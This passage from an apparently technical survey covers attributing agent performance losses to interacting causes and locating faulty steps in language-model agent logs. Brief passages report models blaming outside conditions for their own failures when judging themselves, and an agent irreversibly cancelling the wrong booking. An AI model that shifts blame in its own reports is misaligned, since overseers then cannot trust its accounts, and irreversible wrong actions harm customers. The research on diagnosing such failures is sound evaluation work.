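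Developers may also tune a workflow to pass the audit. Nikolopoulos recommends freezing the workflow before the audit and hiding the exact parameters of the final null worlds. For the bid–ask bounce, for example, the auditor would draw the parameter at random between −0.8 and −0.2 instead of always using −0.5. Developers would practice on a public set of values, and the final test would use a private set.

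This prevents them from tuning to one number, but they still know the type of world. A workflow that stopped trading whenever successive returns were strongly negatively correlated could pass the bounce test for most values in that range and still have its other timing errors. Repeated attempts would also gradually reveal the private set, so the auditor would need to limit the number of attempts or draw new values each time. Nikolopoulos suggests holding back some null worlds and publishing the audit's code and seeds so that others can check the results. The private seeds would have to stay secret until after the test, and the next audit would need new ones.

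## Dividing a loss among causes that act together

Even after an evaluator has ruled out chance, a drop in score may have several causes, and one cause can change the effect of another. Suppose again that the trading agent keeps b = 1 while the signal strength β falls from 1 to 0.25 and the signal's variance v doubles from 1 to 2. The payoff per step falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the evaluator wants to know how much of the loss each change caused.

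If the generator has a separate switch for each of the two changes, the evaluator can run all four combinations. With b = 1, the expected payoff is v(β − ½).

| | β stays at 1 | β falls to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| v stays at 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| v doubles to 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The effect of doubling v depends on whether β has already fallen. If v doubles first, the payoff rises by 0.5, because larger signals bring larger profits while β is 1. The fall in β then lowers the payoff by 1.5. If β falls first, the payoff drops by 0.75 and the agent begins to lose money on its positions. Doubling v then makes those positions larger and lowers the payoff by another 0.25.

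The interaction is the part of the result that the separate effects don't explain. Adding both separate effects to the starting payoff gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25. The actual payoff is −0.5, so the interaction is −0.75. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a history of the subject, gives Yates's definition of an interaction, which includes a factor of one half and would make this one −0.375.

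The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the effect of each cause over every order in which the evaluator could switch the causes on. The share of v is (0.5 − 0.25)/2 = +0.125 and the share of β is (−0.75 − 1.5)/2 = −1.125, which add up to the whole change of −1. With two causes, each share equals the cause's separate effect plus half the interaction.

### Which number answers which question

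| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would doubling v have done by itself? | +0.5 |
| What would the fall in β have done by itself? | −0.75 |
| What would the agent gain now if v returned to 1? | 0.25 |
| What would the agent gain now if β returned to 1? | 1.5 |
| How far is the joint effect from the sum of the separate ones? | −0.75 |
| How can the loss be divided without favoring either order? | +0.125 for v, −1.125 for β |

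An owner deciding what to repair needs the third and fourth rows. The gains in those rows add up to 1.75, more than the whole loss, because restoring β would also make the larger v profitable. The Shapley shares would mislead this owner about v, because its share is positive even though undoing its change would now help.

The generator gives all four payoffs exactly, but they don't determine how to divide the interaction, the part of the loss that appears only when both changes are present. Splitting it equally is a convention that treats the two causes alike. If, according to the log, v doubled a year before β fell, an evaluator could reasonably report +0.5 and −1.5, the effect of each change when it occurred, but those figures still wouldn't identify what to repair.

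The shares also depend on the agent. If it relearned b perfectly after every change, its payoffs would be 0.5, 1.0, 0.031 and 0.0625, and doubling v would help whether it came before or after the change in β. The Shapley shares would then be +0.27 for v and −0.70 for β. These shares divide the unavoidable part of the original loss. Of the avoidable part, 0.14 belongs to v and 0.42 to β. Doubling v raised the best possible payoff but also increased the loss from the agent's outdated b, and v's original share of +0.125 is the net of these two effects.

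Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a single effect because the estimate combines the noise of four runs. With a noise standard deviation of 10, the interaction of −0.75 reaches two standard errors after about 4,300 steps in each of four independent worlds. As with a single change, using the same random draws in every world reduces the data needed, here to eight steps per world if the agent keeps b = 1.

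### Three switches and eight runs

The earlier trading program has separate switches for its regime change, decay and shock. At step 3,000, the regime change multiplies β by 0.4, the decay by 0.25 and the shock by −1. With v = 1 and b = 1, the payoff is β − ½.

| Changes switched on | β | Payoff per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Regime change | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Decay | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shock | −1 | −1.5 |
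| Regime change and decay | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Regime change and shock | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Decay and shock | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| All three | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The total loss is 1.1. Averaging over the six possible orders of the causes gives Shapley shares of −0.95 for the shock and −0.075 for each of the others. Yet removing the shock from the full run would recover only 0.2, because the signal had lost most of its strength. Removing the regime change would lower the payoff to −0.75, because a stronger signal does more damage while its sign is wrong.

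Three causes can interact in pairs and also all together, and these interactions are easy to confuse. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a 27-condition design to study how a prompt's format, persona and urgency affect the code that language models write. It defines the three-way interaction as the actual result minus the sum of the baseline and the three separate effects. For the trader, this gives −0.6 − (0.5 − 0.6 − 0.75 − 2) = +2.25. But that figure includes the interactions between pairs, which total +3.15. The interaction that needs all three changes is 2.25 − 3.15 = −0.9, which has the opposite sign.

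### When there are too many combinations

Each new on-off switch doubles the number of runs, so ten switches need 1,024. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) notes that classical experiments of this kind usually have four factors or fewer. Outside a simulator, even a few factors can take a lot of work to test if each has many settings. For *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), researchers tested a real robot arm by hand in 2,331 configurations of table height, camera position and object position to check how well smaller samples represented the full set.

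The alternative that takes the least computation is to change one factor at a time, but this can't detect interactions, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns. The experiments in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* show how much this can miss. In a grid world, the researchers changed one of five parts at episode 250 of 400: the starting position, the agent's view, how its policy was executed, how obstacles moved or the rewards.

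For DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, the mean success rate over the whole run was 0.687 without a change and between 0.479 and 0.639 with one of the five changes. The five losses all arose in the last 150 episodes and sum to about 1.56 successes per episode over that period. An agent can lose at most one success per episode, so the losses could not add up if all five changes happened together.

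The results also depended on the algorithm. DQN recovered best when the obstacles started moving, but the same change hurt PPO more than any other.

A compromise is to run a carefully chosen part of the full set. For the three-switch trader, a standard half-size design has four runs: one with each change alone and one with all three together. To estimate the effect of the regime change, the evaluator subtracts the average payoff without it from the average with it. Over all eight runs, this difference is exactly zero, but over these four it is −0.35 − (−0.875) = +0.525, a large apparent benefit. The +0.525 is the interaction between the decay and the shock, which these four runs can't separate from the effect of the regime change.

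Statisticians call this aliasing. According to *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025), designers who know little in advance commonly assume that interactions among many factors matter less than simple effects, and choose their runs accordingly. That assumption fails for the trader because the three changes multiply one another. An evaluator who knows the generator's formula can often see this problem before choosing the runs.

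Larger samples can make it possible to estimate each pairwise interaction separately. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents for a language model, used 167 configurations to estimate 22 main effects and 28 pairwise interactions. Some combinations were run once and others seven times, so some estimates were more precise than others.

An evaluator who needs only the Shapley shares can draw random orders of the switches instead of running every combination. With ten switches, each order takes 11 runs, and averaging over more orders brings the estimates closer to the exact shares.

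### Dividing a loss from recorded data

Without a generator, nobody can switch a change off, and recorded data may not show that anything changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its position through a camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The two changes cancel out, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. In a synthetic world, switching on either change alone would lower this to 30%.

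If the recorded data contain enough information, researchers can reweight them to estimate results for combinations of changes that were never run. Zhang and colleagues start from a causal graph that divides the data into separate mechanisms. They train classifiers to distinguish old data from new, then use the classifiers' probabilities to weight each old example so that the old data resemble what would be seen if only the chosen mechanisms had changed. The average loss on the weighted data is the estimate for that combination. They then use Shapley values to divide the total change in loss among the mechanisms.

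They check this on a problem much like the trader's. A model predicts Y as 0.9X, while the true relation is Y = X plus noise, and X has mean 0 and variance 0.5. Suppose the mean of X moves to 2 and the true slope falls to 0.5. Their formulas show that the squared error rises by 0.04 if only the mean changes, by 0.075 if only the slope changes, and by 0.715 if both change. The remaining 0.6 comes from the interaction between the two changes. Shapley values split it equally, so the mean's share is 0.34 and the slope's is 0.375. In simulations with 10,000 samples from each period, their estimates matched the formulas apart from noise in the weights.

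The method relies on a correct graph. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the slope but gave the method a graph with the arrow reversed, it attributed the loss to both mechanisms. With the correct graph, it attributed none of the loss to the distribution of X, which had not changed.

In a test with five variables, the method attributed the loss to the right mechanism when only one had changed. In one case where two had changed, Zhang and colleagues say that each change's true contribution is not exactly known. They could have calculated it by running their generator with each change alone, which would have made the test stricter.

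The method also assumes that anything possible in the new data was possible in the old. Even when that holds, the weights can be unusable. In the trading problem, reweighting the old data to match a doubled v gives each old signal x the weight e^(x²/4)/√2. The weight is about 39 at x = 4, and the variance of the weights is infinite, so a few rare signals would dominate the estimate however long the record was. Reweighting the new data to resemble the old works much better here, because no weight exceeds √2.

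A Shapley share doesn't predict what a repair will achieve. In a hospital example with real patient records, Zhang and colleagues attributed 29.5% of a model's added error to a shift in patients' ages, which they had partly created by removing older patients from the training data. Adding older patients and retraining reduced the added error by 36.6%.

### Comparing losses where the data overlap

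*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a loss into three parts without needing a causal graph. One part measures the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, using only inputs that are common in both periods. The other two cover the move from the old inputs to these shared ones, and from the shared inputs to the new ones.

They tested the split on census data with shifts they had constructed. They withheld education from a model that predicted whether people in West Virginia had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The split attributed about 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation and 2.1 to changed inputs, with standard errors of about one point on each of the three parts. When they restored education to the data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. As in world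 B, a missing variable had made the relation appear to change, and the split alone could not have shown this.

In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The split correctly attributed 17.2 points to unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing to a changed relation. But because the training data contained nobody over 25, the split would also have attributed any change in the relation for older people to unfamiliar inputs. The method fails completely if the two periods have no inputs in common, and it handles only two periods at a time.

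### Looking for individual variables

Knowing that the inputs changed is of limited use when there are dozens of them. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) first divide the loss among groups of variables in a fixed order. They replace the old distribution of baseline variables, such as age and sex, with the new one, then do the same for the other inputs, and finally for the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Within the last two parts of the loss, they score each variable by how well a shift in it would explain why performance changed more for some people than for others.

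The method requires overlap between the old and new data and a guess about the form each shift takes, but not a full causal graph. It doesn't break down the baseline variables.

Feng and colleagues tested the scores in simulations. In one, the variable Z₁ influenced Z₂, and only the distribution of Z₁ changed. Their method ranked Z₁ first, while three other methods attributed the loss to Z₂.

In another simulation, Feng and colleagues changed how strongly several variables affected the outcome. The coefficient of Z₁ went from 0.4 to −0.4 and that of Z₂ from 2 to 0.8. No two methods ranked the variables the same way. Feng and colleagues' method put Z₁ first, although Z₂'s coefficient changed more. Because each method defined importance differently, the researchers couldn't use the true coefficients to determine which ranking was right. They therefore updated the model using only the top one,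 two or three variables from each ranking, and their own ranking gave the best results.

The trading problem illustrates how much the definitions matter. The table shows how each method divides the loss of 1 from the four-run example, assuming perfect estimates.

| Method | Share of v, the change in inputs | Share of β, the change in relation |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, inputs replaced first | +0.50 | −1.50 |
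| Zhang and colleagues, average over both orders | +0.125 | −1.125 |
| Cai and colleagues, comparison on shared inputs | −0.07 | −0.93 |

β is the main cause in all three, but they differ on whether the change in v helped. Cai and colleagues also suggest other definitions of the shared inputs, one of which changes their row to −0.14 and −0.86. In their own data, the choice of definition made little difference to the conclusions.

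Later work mostly extends these methods to new questions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any subgroup suffers an unacceptably large loss, and which shifts explain it. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies reweighting and Shapley values to programs that outline structures in medical images, for example to separate the effect of a change in how experts label the images from the effect of a change of scanner. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values for subgroups to explain why a model's predictions have shifted. The causes still interact, and Shapley values still divide the effects of those interactions by convention.

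### When the agent's actions change the data

These methods were built for models that only make predictions. An agent's actions help determine what it sees next, so a single fault can change all of its later inputs.

In the earlier example, a machine corrects half its distance from a target at every step. At distance s, its penalty is 1.5s² plus the square of the intended correction, or 1.75s² in total. With noise of variance 1, the next position is 0.5s + noise, so the average of s² is 1.33 and the average penalty is 2.33. If a worn motor makes only half of each intended correction, the next position becomes 0.75s + noise, the average of s² rises to 2.29 and the average penalty rises to 4.

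The penalty at any given distance is still 1.75s², so a method that treats distance as the input and penalty as the outcome would attribute the entire loss to changed inputs. An owner might then train the agent on more distant positions, even though the cause is the motor. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* classifies such changes in the visited states as consequences of a shift and reserves the word "source" for the mechanism that changed.

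A causal graph could include the link from each correction to the next position. But reweighting a whole run means multiplying the weights for every step, and the variance of the product grows very quickly with the run's length. Zhang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

Other researchers divide an action's effect among the different ways it changes the outcome. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but they estimated an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10. Of those 82 percentage points, they attributed 37.4 to the different decisions that the clinician and the assistant would have made afterwards, and 44.6 to the change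 in the patient's condition.

As with v and β, these two parts need not add up to the total if the researchers measure each while holding the other at its recorded values. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore measure the effect through later decisions first. They then measure the effect through the patient's condition by starting from the run with the override and calculating what would be lost if the condition had not responded to it. The parts then always add up to the total, because the second measurement includes the interaction. They use Shapley values to divide the first effect between the clinician and the assistant.

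Another identification problem is that records alone can't determine what would have happened after a different action. A synthetic environment can rerun the case with that action and the same random draws. But another program with the same probabilities might use its draws differently and give a different answer for that case, so averages over many cases are safer.

With any method, the evaluator has to let the agent respond to its new circumstances. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) does this when dividing credit for an outcome among the actions in a run. It keeps the recorded action while the altered run is still in the recorded state, and draws a new action from the agent's policy once the state differs.

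An evaluator can divide a loss for such an agent by running every combination of switches from the same saved state. If the agent also learns during the run, each combination needs its own copy of the agent.

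## Language-model agents: locating the fault in a long task

A language-model agent may take fifty steps to answer one question, searching the web, opening files, calling tools and passing messages to other agents. If the answer is wrong, the owner has the log of one failed run and wants to know which step went wrong, which component needs repair, or whether something outside the agent changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a 2026 survey, points out that a traditional program raises an error where it fails. An agent can continue after a bad early decision without raising an error, and the consequences may appear only many steps later.

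To test a method for locating faults, an evaluator needs logs in which the faulty step is already known. People can read the logs and judge which step was faulty, the evaluator can plant a fault at a chosen step, or a program can replay the run from each step to find where success became impossible. These three approaches can give different answers for the same run.

### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave the definition that most later work starts from. A mistake at step t of a failed run is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that mistake is replaced with a correct action, the earlier steps are kept and the later ones are adjusted. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest is treated as the decisive error.

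Suppose an airline's agent has to move a customer to a later flight. At step 3 it misreads the date, at step 5 it cancels the wrong booking, which nobody can undo, and at step 9 it hands the customer over to a human.

| Source of the label | Step it would name | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Probably 3, where the trouble began | Slow, and readers disagree |
| Replay | 5, after which success was impossible | Needs a world that can be reset and a known solution |
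| Planted fault | 2, if the evaluator had put a wrong date in a tool's reply there | Planted faults may not resemble natural ones |

Read literally, the definition can count a harmless mistake as the decisive error, because it also corrects the later actions. If the agent also misspelled a name in an internal note at step 1, correcting the spelling and everything after it would produce a successful run, so the misspelling would be the decisive error. The human annotators avoided this by judging which mistakes were serious enough to cause the failure.

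The alternative is to correct one step and let the agent continue by itself. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that does this by changing an intermediate state and checking whether the failure disappears. But a rerun can also succeed by luck, so one success is only weak evidence that the corrected step was at fault.

### Who&When and its human labels

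Zhang, Yin and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a team of agents for that run's question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the runs, or nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those until they agreed. Labeling was difficult partly because several agents had often made mistakes in the same run, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

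The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the errors in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw. In the third, a binary search, it repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error until one step remained. The table averages results from tests in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it was not.

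| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

No single method achieved both of the paper's best-known results. On average, reading everything at once identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time, and going step by step identified the step at fault 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would find the right step 11.6% of the time, so 14.2% is a very small improvement.

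Reading the whole log at once was better at finding roughly where the fault occurred. On Magentic-One's logs, this method came within five steps of the human label 43.1% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which Magentic-One agent was most often at fault, which may be enough for an owner deciding where to start.

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers use models to label failures instead. *ReCast* (2026) used three leading models, each of which labeled the faulty step in 1,496 failed runs. All valid labels agreed in 766 runs, two of three agreed in 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. The models may share the same biases in locating faults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

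One of those habits is to judge a failure differently depending on the role the model plays. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, wrote 200 failures that were deliberately ambiguous, so that either the agent or an outside cause could be at fault. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. When two agents had worked together, the verdict changed in 26% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 39% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In most of these cases, the model attributed the failure to outside conditions when it was judging itself and to the agent when it was the reviewer.

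### What replay found

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses replay to label failures in τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Success depends only on the final state of a database, so a program can check it exactly.

The program applies the correct changes to a fresh database and records the result. It then replays a failed run up to a given step, applies the remaining correct changes, and checks whether the database reaches the recorded state. The decisive step is the first one after which the database can no longer reach that state.

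Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. In the other 530, the agent stopped too early, often by passing the customer to a human, while success was still possible. Naagarajan and Streif labeled these failures by convention at the point where the agent stopped, which is almost always the end of the run.

This convention makes the labels easy to guess. In three sets of runs by Llama models, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o was given the full logs and did worse, mostly because it looked for an early cause.

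Much of this gap came from how the label was defined. Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, that when an agent gives up, the label marks the point where it gives up. The model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

The last-step rule had no such advantage on failures where replay could confirm a decisive step. On 38 of these, the best of three simple rules (always first, always middle or always last) was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. Guessing did so well because the runs were very short, so this small group is weak evidence of how hard it is to find a fault in a long log.

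The same check changes how to interpret earlier results on Who&When, where people wrote the labels. The fixed rule in the table gives the same step number for every run. Naagarajan and Streif chose that number using half of the runs and tested it on the other half. The remaining rows are published results, including those of the newer systems CORRECT, AgenTracer, CHIEF and RAFFLES.

| Method | Right step, generated teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
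|---|---|---|
| Fixed step number | 26.0% | 13.4% |
| Best original result, 2025 | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2% |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer on generated teams | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | Not listed | 29.3% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |

The original methods were no more accurate than a rule that ignores the log. On the generated teams, always naming the second step matched their accuracy. Later systems are more accurate, and RAFFLES is right about twice as often as the fixed rule on both kinds of team. On Magentic-One, however, only CHIEF and RAFFLES clearly beat rules that always name the first, middle or last step, and because there are only 58 runs, their true advantage could be as small as two percentage points.

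An accuracy figure therefore needs to be reported alongside a position rule. It also helps to know what share of the failures had a decisive step, which varies widely. Replay found a decisive step in 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures in a telecom version of the customer-service test, but in none of Mistral-Small-24B's 30 failures on airline tasks. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% if recovery meant that the repaired code passed its tests, and 52.4% if it meant only that the standard patch could still be applied.

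Replay tries only the known correct changes, so if the agent mistakenly cancels a booking it should have kept, replay counts the goal as lost even if one extra action could restore the booking. Replay also requires an environment that can be reset, which most live services cannot. *SIRCA* (2026) works without replay by starting from a user's complaint and tracing the problem back through the log. It relies on a language model to judge which proposed repair would have prevented the problem, so it has the same weaknesses as other methods based on judgement.

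### Faults planted at a known step

An evaluator who plants a fault knows exactly where it is. Zhu and Pu (2026) did this in *TelemetrySuffBench* to find out how much of a log a model needs to locate an error. The task in each run is to update one record and then check the result. At a chosen step, the generator inserts a reference that is valid but belongs to a different record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step looks up the reference. The update then succeeds on the wrong record, and the final check fails.

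The main dataset has 96 clean runs and 216 faulty ones. The faulty runs come in 108 pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and symptoms, but the fault enters at a different step in each. The faults are spread evenly across nine types of component, such as memory, planning and tool calls.

Zhu and Pu tested five leading language models. With the full log, they named the right step between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. With reduced logs, such as those limited to fields that common monitoring standards cover, the models still recognized nearly every failed run, because the log recorded the failed check at the end. But none found the right step more than 0.5% of the time.

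Removing the reference that each component had selected lowered step accuracy to zero for every model. Without that field, the two logs in each pair are identical, as the records of worlds A and B were, so any answer can be right for at most one of them. This proves that no method could do well. But choosing at random between the two possible origins would still be right half the time, so the models must have named some other step or given no valid answer.

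When two logs are identical, the best response is to say that the cause can't be determined. Zhu and Pu instructed the models to name a step only if the evidence supported a single origin. This instruction reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models, but the other two still named a step in every case.

These logs come from scripted workflows with one family of fault, so even 97.2% doesn't show that a model could debug a messy run by Magentic-One. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers more ordinary problems, including slow tools, corrupted replies and messages sent to the wrong agent. For each planted fault, it compares the run with a fault-free run on the same input to check that the fault left a visible difference in the log. Even a visible fault may not be the reason the task failed.

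AgenTracer combines planted mistakes with replay to produce labeled failures, then trains a small model on them. This gives more examples than human experts could label, but it means training the model on artificial mistakes.

### Which component to repair

Even when everyone agrees on the faulty step, they may disagree about what to fix. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, studied an agent that answers research questions about companies, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and seven tools. They ran it three times on each of nine questions and examined the 20 runs that failed. (Repeated runs of this agent also vary a good deal by chance.)

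A second language model read each log and described the fault. Galeone and colleagues then used fixed rules to assign each failure to whoever would have to fix it. They traced 13 failures to the agent's written instructions, 3 to its tools, 4 to the model itself and none to the data.

To check these diagnoses, the researchers gave the same logs to four other language models, without the first model's answers. Their diagnoses described the same fault as the original in 75 of 80 comparisons, but the two locations given for the fault were within five log entries of each other in only 45 of the 80.

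They disagreed almost completely about which component was at fault. The readers blamed the model in 66 of 80 cases and the instructions in one. In one run, for example, the agent opened a company's 2024 annual report when the 2025 report was in the same search results. Galeone and colleagues counted this as a fault in the instructions, because an instruction to check the year could prevent it. It is just as reasonable to say that a competent model should check the year without being told. The figure of 13 out of 20 therefore reflects who could fix the fault, and it would be misleading to use it to judge who made the mistake.

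No failures were attributed to data, for a similar reason. Under the rules, a failure counts as a data fault only if the right material could not reach the agent. If the material was available and the agent didn't look for it, the failure counts as a fault in the instructions.

Repairing a fault would be stronger evidence than any of these labels. Galeone and colleagues used an automated program to improve the agent's instructions on a separate set of 18 practice questions. The agent's accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on those questions but by only 1.5 on the nine test questions, well within chance variation. The new instructions dealt with ambiguities in the practice questions, so this was not a direct test of the 13 diagnoses. The result does show that a fault in the instructions can be hard to fix in a way that helps with new questions.

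Repeated runs can also disprove a diagnosis. In one case, the diagnosing model wrote that changing a single decision would have corrected all the later calculations. In another run of the same question, the agent had made the changed decision and still failed all eight checks.

### Whether the world or the agent changed

Sometimes the faulty step used to be correct. For example, an agent may remember where a website's download button was and click there after a redesign has moved it. The click meets the definition of a decisive error, but an evaluator with a copy of the old website can run the agent there with the same memory to show that the redesign was responsible.

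*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) introduces a module that lets an agent make a similar check without the old website. The module compares each result with what happened when the agent took the same action in the same situation before. If several results in a row are surprising, the agent repeats the action to learn how the world behaves now, and replaces its old memories. If it can't repeat the action, it sets the doubtful memory aside and waits for the situation to come up again. The method also covers changes that are invisible on the page, such as when a user starts to dislike a result that looks the same as before.

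Checking takes only one repeat when an action always has the same result, but many more when results are random. Under Yin and Du's formula, an action with two possible outcomes needs about 220 repeats for 95% confidence that each outcome's estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one.

The agent itself can also change, or seem to change, during a long task. Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026), in *FINPERSONA-BENCH*, tested whether trading agents keep to their written instructions over 200 simulated days. Their program generates a market price, which the agent sees, and the asset's true value, which is hidden from it. In one scenario, a bubble carries the price far above the true value. In another, a crash pushes the price below it. In the third, the market is flat and the price moves randomly around the true value.

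Eighteen language models received a conservative, balanced or aggressive profile, with an ideal cash share of 100%, 50% or 20% respectively. Some agents received their instructions only at the start, while others also received a short reminder every day.

The flat market is the most useful for diagnosis because the generator's settings stay the same throughout, so a change in market regime cannot explain a lasting change in an agent's behavior. An agent that sells during a crash, by contrast, may be reacting sensibly or may have lost track of its instructions. In the flat market, agents without reminders kept a fairly steady distance from their cash targets for the first 100 days, then moved further away. Over the whole period, the average distance was 0.391 without reminders and 0.342 with them, where 0 is a perfect match.

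Safder and colleagues conclude that instructions gradually lose their influence as market information accumulates. An agent's growing distance from its target share of cash does not prove this, because that share depends on all its past trades. An agent that spends 1% of its cash every few days will move steadily away from a target of 100%, even if its decision rule never changes. The paper's formula also bases the agent's choice only on its profile and the current day's information, so there would be no accumulated text to weaken the instructions.

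The evidence from the crash has a similar problem. Agents without reminders lost more, and the gap was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first. A fixed difference in risk-taking can produce a growing gap if the price falls become larger, although Safder and colleagues argue that it would have produced a constant one. For example, an agent with 60% of its money in the asset loses 0.5 percentage points more than one with 50% when the price falls by 5%, and 2.2 points more when it falls by 22%. The gap between these two agents also grows 4.4-fold, even though neither has changed its behavior.

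A cleaner test would show the model the same day's prices and the same portfolio twice, once with the full history of the run and once without it. If its orders differed, the history would be the cause.

Reminders sometimes made the results worse. In the bubble, the share of decisions that made sense given the asset's true value fell from 85.9% without reminders to 78.4% with them. In the flat market, reminders helped conservative agents in 17 of 18 models but moved aggressive agents further from their target in 16 of 18. The aggressive reminder was to be decisive and chase big wins, which is poor advice in a market with no trend.

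A placebo test suggests that the content of the reminders changed how far the agents were from their targets. Safder and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a neutral notice, the same length as the reminder, each day in the flat market. The aggressive agent's distance from its target was 0.188 with no added text, 0.191 with the notice and 0.300 with the reminder. The corresponding distances for the conservative agent were 0.903, 0.950 and 0.730.

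A distance of 0.903 means that an agent meant to hold only cash held almost none. The agent's profile may explain this better than forgetting does. It describes a cautious investor who likes index funds and bonds, but doesn't mention holding 100% cash. When Safder and colleagues replaced the profile with two plain sentences that included the target, conservative agents on all three models tested matched it exactly, with or without reminders.

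## Whether findings from synthetic environments hold elsewhere

Safder and colleagues could trace the behavior of their conservative agents to the wording of a profile because they controlled the market, the profile and the reminders. The owner of an agent in a real market controls much less, and a real loss may have a cause that no synthetic market generator includes.

The main objection to synthetic environments is that causes are identifiable in them only because the designer has allowed so few. Suppose the trading agent has b = 1, β is 1 and the signal has variance 1, so it earns 0.5 per step. If its broker then starts filling every order one step late, the agent holds the position it chose for the previous signal, which is unrelated to the next return. That position earns nothing on average, but the risk penalty still applies, so the agent's average payoff falls to −0.5.

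A generator that can change only β gives a score of −0.5 only when β = 0. An evaluator who matched this generator to the score would therefore conclude that the signal had disappeared, although its strength had not changed. Comparing the recorded signals with the returns would expose the mistake, but an evaluator who trusted the generator would have no reason to check.

Designers often have good reasons to leave features of real environments out of synthetic ones. Pleiss and colleagues note that they can calculate regret exactly only because their worlds have no sudden jumps in the dynamics, severe bottlenecks or heavy-tailed distributions. Other omissions are harder to defend. *OEBench* (2023) compared six popular synthetic streams, including STAGGER, SEA and the rotating hyperplane, with a collection of real ones. The synthetic streams had no missing values, fewer anomalies and a much narrower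 range of drift, and algorithms that did well on them did not necessarily do well on real data.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis is right inside the environment | The generator's log, and paired runs with and without the change |
| Agents rank the same way outside the environment | Scores for the same agents in both places |
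| The same cause explains a particular real failure | A test on the real system or its records that would come out differently if something else were the cause |

Most of the experiments described so far support conclusions only about why an agent fails inside the synthetic environment. Even if those conclusions are correct, agents may rank differently elsewhere, or rank the same but fail for different reasons.

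### Planting known changes in real data

A middle course is to take real data and plant a change in them. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, did this with seven datasets on subjects such as electricity prices, forest cover and gas sensors. They shuffled each dataset to break up any drift it already contained. Then they picked a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through and altered the examples after it in one of four ways:

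- **Filtered inputs:** they dropped every example in which one chosen measurement was above its earlier median.
- **Reordered inputs:** they rearranged the columns, so that measurements appeared in each other's places.
- **Rarer class:** they randomly dropped examples of one class.
- **Swapped label:** they gave every example of one class the label of another.

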